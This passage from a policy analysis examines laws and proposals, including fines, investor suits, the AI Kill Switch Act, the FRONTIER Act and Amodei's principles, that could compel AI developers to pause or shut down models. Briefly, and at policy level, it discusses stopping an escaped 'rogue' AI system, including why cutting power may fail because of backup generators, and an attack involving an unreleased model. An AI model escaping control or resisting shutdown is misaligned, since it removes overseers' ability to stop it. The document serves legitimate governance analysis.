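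The Commission can, however, make a pause binding indirectly. Before it orders anything, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. A company could offer to keep a model off the market until the model passed a specified test. After the decision, the company could no longer change the test by revising its policy. This would meet the last condition, which none of the company frameworks does.

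### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of having to pay it, *q*, multiplied by its size, *F*, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, *G*:

- *q* × *F* > *G*.

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly that of OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, takes in about $137 million a day, or $5.7 million an hour. Suppose it would gain $200 million by skipping a pause.

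| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of paying that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | None is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 13% |

If California could count each day of training as a separate violation, the fine for the 91 days from 2 March to the end of May would reach $91 million. That is less than half the gain, and the state would have to win every count to collect it.

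The European maximum is 3%, but the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so a first fine would probably be well below that. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine and do so sooner.

Small fines can still have some effect, because a lawsuit also brings documents and witnesses into public view, and executives may dislike an official finding that they broke their own safety rules. But those effects depend on reputation, which voluntary promises already rely on.

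### Claims by consumers and investors

Under US consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about something that matters to their choice. That could include a company that advertised a firm promise to pause but never intended to keep it.

A regulator would find it hard to prove that an ordinary chatbot customer cared about the pause clause, though Amodei has helped by writing that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. However, a company that publicly changes its policy isn't deceiving people who sign up afterwards, and a statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing misleads hardly anyone. A first case of deception usually leads to an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Such an order could still be valuable, because it could bind the company to a promise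 it had been free to change.

Investors have better-developed rights. Anthropic has been listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and investors who bought shares relying on a materially false statement in its prospectus can claim their losses, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead them. This liability may already have affected what Anthropic discloses, since its amended prospectus was firmer about the threshold for automated research than the system card dated a day earlier. The two documents covered different questions, but lawyers who worry about investors' claims tend to insist on disclosing bad news.

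These claims do little to compel a pause. Investors can recover money if the share price falls after the truth comes out, but they have no loss to recover if a secret breach raises profits. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Someone who bought shares after that warning can't easily claim to have expected safety always to come first.

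Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue over that balance if they together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gave a share price of about $99 for 30 November, at which $2 million buys roughly 20,200 shares. A small group of wealthy people could therefore bring a case. They would probably lose, because directors are protected if they made an informed decision without a conflict of interest and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. The same rule protects directors who pause if shareholders sue over lost profits.

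Under the general law of liability, people can sue over harm caused by a model only after it has occurred. A broken promise to pause could then serve as evidence that the company knew the danger, which gives its lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. Some plaintiffs are suing before harm occurs. A headline in Actualno refers to a suit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

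### What the White House has used so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and carries no penalty, so on its own it can't force a company to pause. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If a signatory broke the accord while telling customers or investors that it was complying, that false statement could support one of the claims above.

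The US government has compelled one stop. In June it used export controls, a much older legal tool, against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order named a company, defined the action and took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't change it.

The government published no threshold and no evidence, so nobody else could check what had triggered its action. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreigners, which makes them a poor match for a model that might be just as dangerous in American hands. The administration has since drawn up a broader framework for new models. It had not released the framework when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Developers can't plan for a secret rule, and the public can't tell whether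 the government has applied it fairly or waived it.

### The proposals before Congress

Several proposals would give the US government explicit power to stop a model. They differ mostly in how serious the situation must be before the government can use that power, and in whether it applies to training.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | Would it reach training? | Status at the start of December 2026 |
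|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Risk of catastrophic harm | Apparently not for unreleased models | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes | In the House, with a revision promised |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable and imminent large-scale harm | No, only release and use | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |
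| Amodei's outline | A government agency | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | Yes | No bill text |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not reported | AI that surpasses human abilities | Yes | Introduced in September |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody named | A capability limit without safeguards | Yes | A company post |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability "to throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

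Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On the invented figures above, a developer that defied an order would, at the maximum fine, owe more than its $200 million gain after ten days, so this penalty could deter a large company where California's couldn't.

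The bill covers less than its name suggests, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced it in response to the Hugging Face break-in, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill as written might not have applied to that attack, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

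The revenue test may leave another gap. The law covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new flagship would have no earnings from the previous year, so the law would not cover it in its first months, when people know least about it. The gap largely disappears if "system" means a whole product such as ChatGPT.

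Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would trigger a shutdown, what would shut off, and when this would be justified. The bill names the department that decides. The other two objections are stronger, because a company could run the same model in a chatbot, a hospital system and its own research, and a shutdown would have very different consequences in each. The department's rules, due 90 days after the bill became law, could require a separate switch for each use.

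An order also has to work if the company can't or won't obey it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied whether US authorities could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a company refuses to act, the realistic route is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

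The duty to maintain a shutdown ability reduces the need for anyone to cut the power, since the company can then halt its own model within seconds. The duty helps only while the company cooperates and controls the hardware the model runs on. Regular tests in front of an official would show whether the shutdown mechanism worked.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would allow more government intervention in a company's work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A new under secretary could also license independent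 organisations to assess developers.

Requiring harm to be "imminent" is a strict condition for a development pause. A half-trained model that could help design a virus might be months from harming anyone, and the best time to stop its training would be before the harm became imminent.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, set a higher threshold for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other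 agency or official could suspend a model.

Involving a judge has some merit, since a court could have asked for evidence to support the Fable 5 order, and none was published. But a developer could carry on while the case was heard, and the draft gave the government no power to stop training. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

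The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories they check. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. This change doesn't address the narrow power to block a model.

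### Amodei's outline of 30 November

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Six weeks after the leak, he proposed a considerably stronger law than Anthropic's draft. He set out five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
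2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block release, internal use and training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and would block training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

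The second and fifth principles would turn the if-then rule in the companies' frameworks into law. An agency would set both the threshold and the safeguards, so a developer couldn't avoid a pause by changing either. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with an unusually full summary, notes that the fifth principle would cover more than models that present an imminent risk. This broader scope is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. The outline also includes a defined administrative process for blocking a model, though Amodei hasn't published bill text specifying deadlines, appeals or penalties.

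He calls the waiting period a "control rod" for AI that helps build AI, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If each model has to help build the next one, this takes *T* days, and the law adds a wait of *W* days, a developer can produce 365 / (*T* + *W*) generations a year.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
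|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 a year | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 4.1 | 3.0 |

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. The table supports him, because even with a 90-day wait, a developer that cut its building time from 180 days to 30 would more than double its pace. It also supports Amodei's more limited claim, because without the wait the pace would rise sixfold. Holding the pace steady seems to require a longer wait, which the agency could impose. In practice the limit would be looser than the table shows, because developers could keep working with older models while they waited.

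### Objections to a law on pacing

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think approving models one by one can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They worry that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for a law that blocks a model only after the agency has shown it is dangerous. It is less serious if the developer must show that the model is safe, because work then stops when the danger is uncertain. But an agency that applied that rule strictly might approve no new models.

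Common Dreams reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and temporarily pause advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. The temporary pause would have a clear trigger that requires no case-by-case judgement, since anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law. The permanent ban would still depend on measuring capabilities, because a regulator would have to decide when a model in training was about to surpass people. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

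Opponents of any slowdown also point to China. Hot Air argues that the law would bind only American laboratories and cites a Chinese model that one index places 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates the gap at six to 12 months. If the wait delayed American developers by two to three months per generation and Chinese developers didn't slow down, even that lead could be gone in two to six generations. Amodei would widen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights. His proposal therefore depends on export controls working fairly well. If the controls failed, Congress would have a strong reason to shorten the wait.

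David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made a different objection in August to an earlier plan for government testing. He called the plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted long delays and regulatory capture, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Delay is partly the purpose of Amodei's law, but a shortage of testers would slow a harmless model as much as a dangerous one. Congress could limit such delays by setting a deadline for each decision and paying for enough staff. Tests that finished within the 60 to 90 days wouldn't postpone a model's use in further research.

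Capture is harder to rule out. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and people close to it have built or funded most of the organisations that can do the testing. It offers little evidence that this biases their work, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments. Still, few people outside these circles have the skills to do this testing, so the government would probably need to train its own testers. Amodei's outline allows for evaluators who work directly for the government.

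The size of the companies covered matters too. According to a complaint that Hot Air reproduces, sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, while the strongest models now use about 10²⁷. If so, the definition would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the strongest ones, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that his rules would fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Congress could easily choose a higher threshold.

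Most of the people who doubt Amodei's sincerity like the outline. Bullock called the essay very good, but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. Amodei has promised to make passing these principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

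### OpenAI's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

The proposal fails most of the test of enforceability because it doesn't specify who would make the judgement, what the penalty would be or who could complain. The trigger would also be hard to establish because, as InfoCom reports, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. A law could require every developer to run the same test on the same secret text in front of an inspector.

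Developers who agreed among themselves to hold back their products might also violate competition law, even if their motive was safety. A statute or an explicit exemption would remove that risk, and a statute would also bind companies that didn't want to join. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage is a better argument for a binding law than for another voluntary standard.

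### What is likely to pass

None of these federal proposals is law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce it.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that they could pass a bill but that the White House may not welcome it. Trump has dismissed the calls for regulation and called the fear that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and so the votes of many Republicans. Both House bills that would let an official order a stop have Republican and Democratic sponsors.

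*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to act unless Congress does. Their power to do so depends partly on what Congress passes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws more protective than the federal rules, but its text hasn't appeared. Amodei and Lieu also want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, New York could restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases that it dropped from the RAISE Act.
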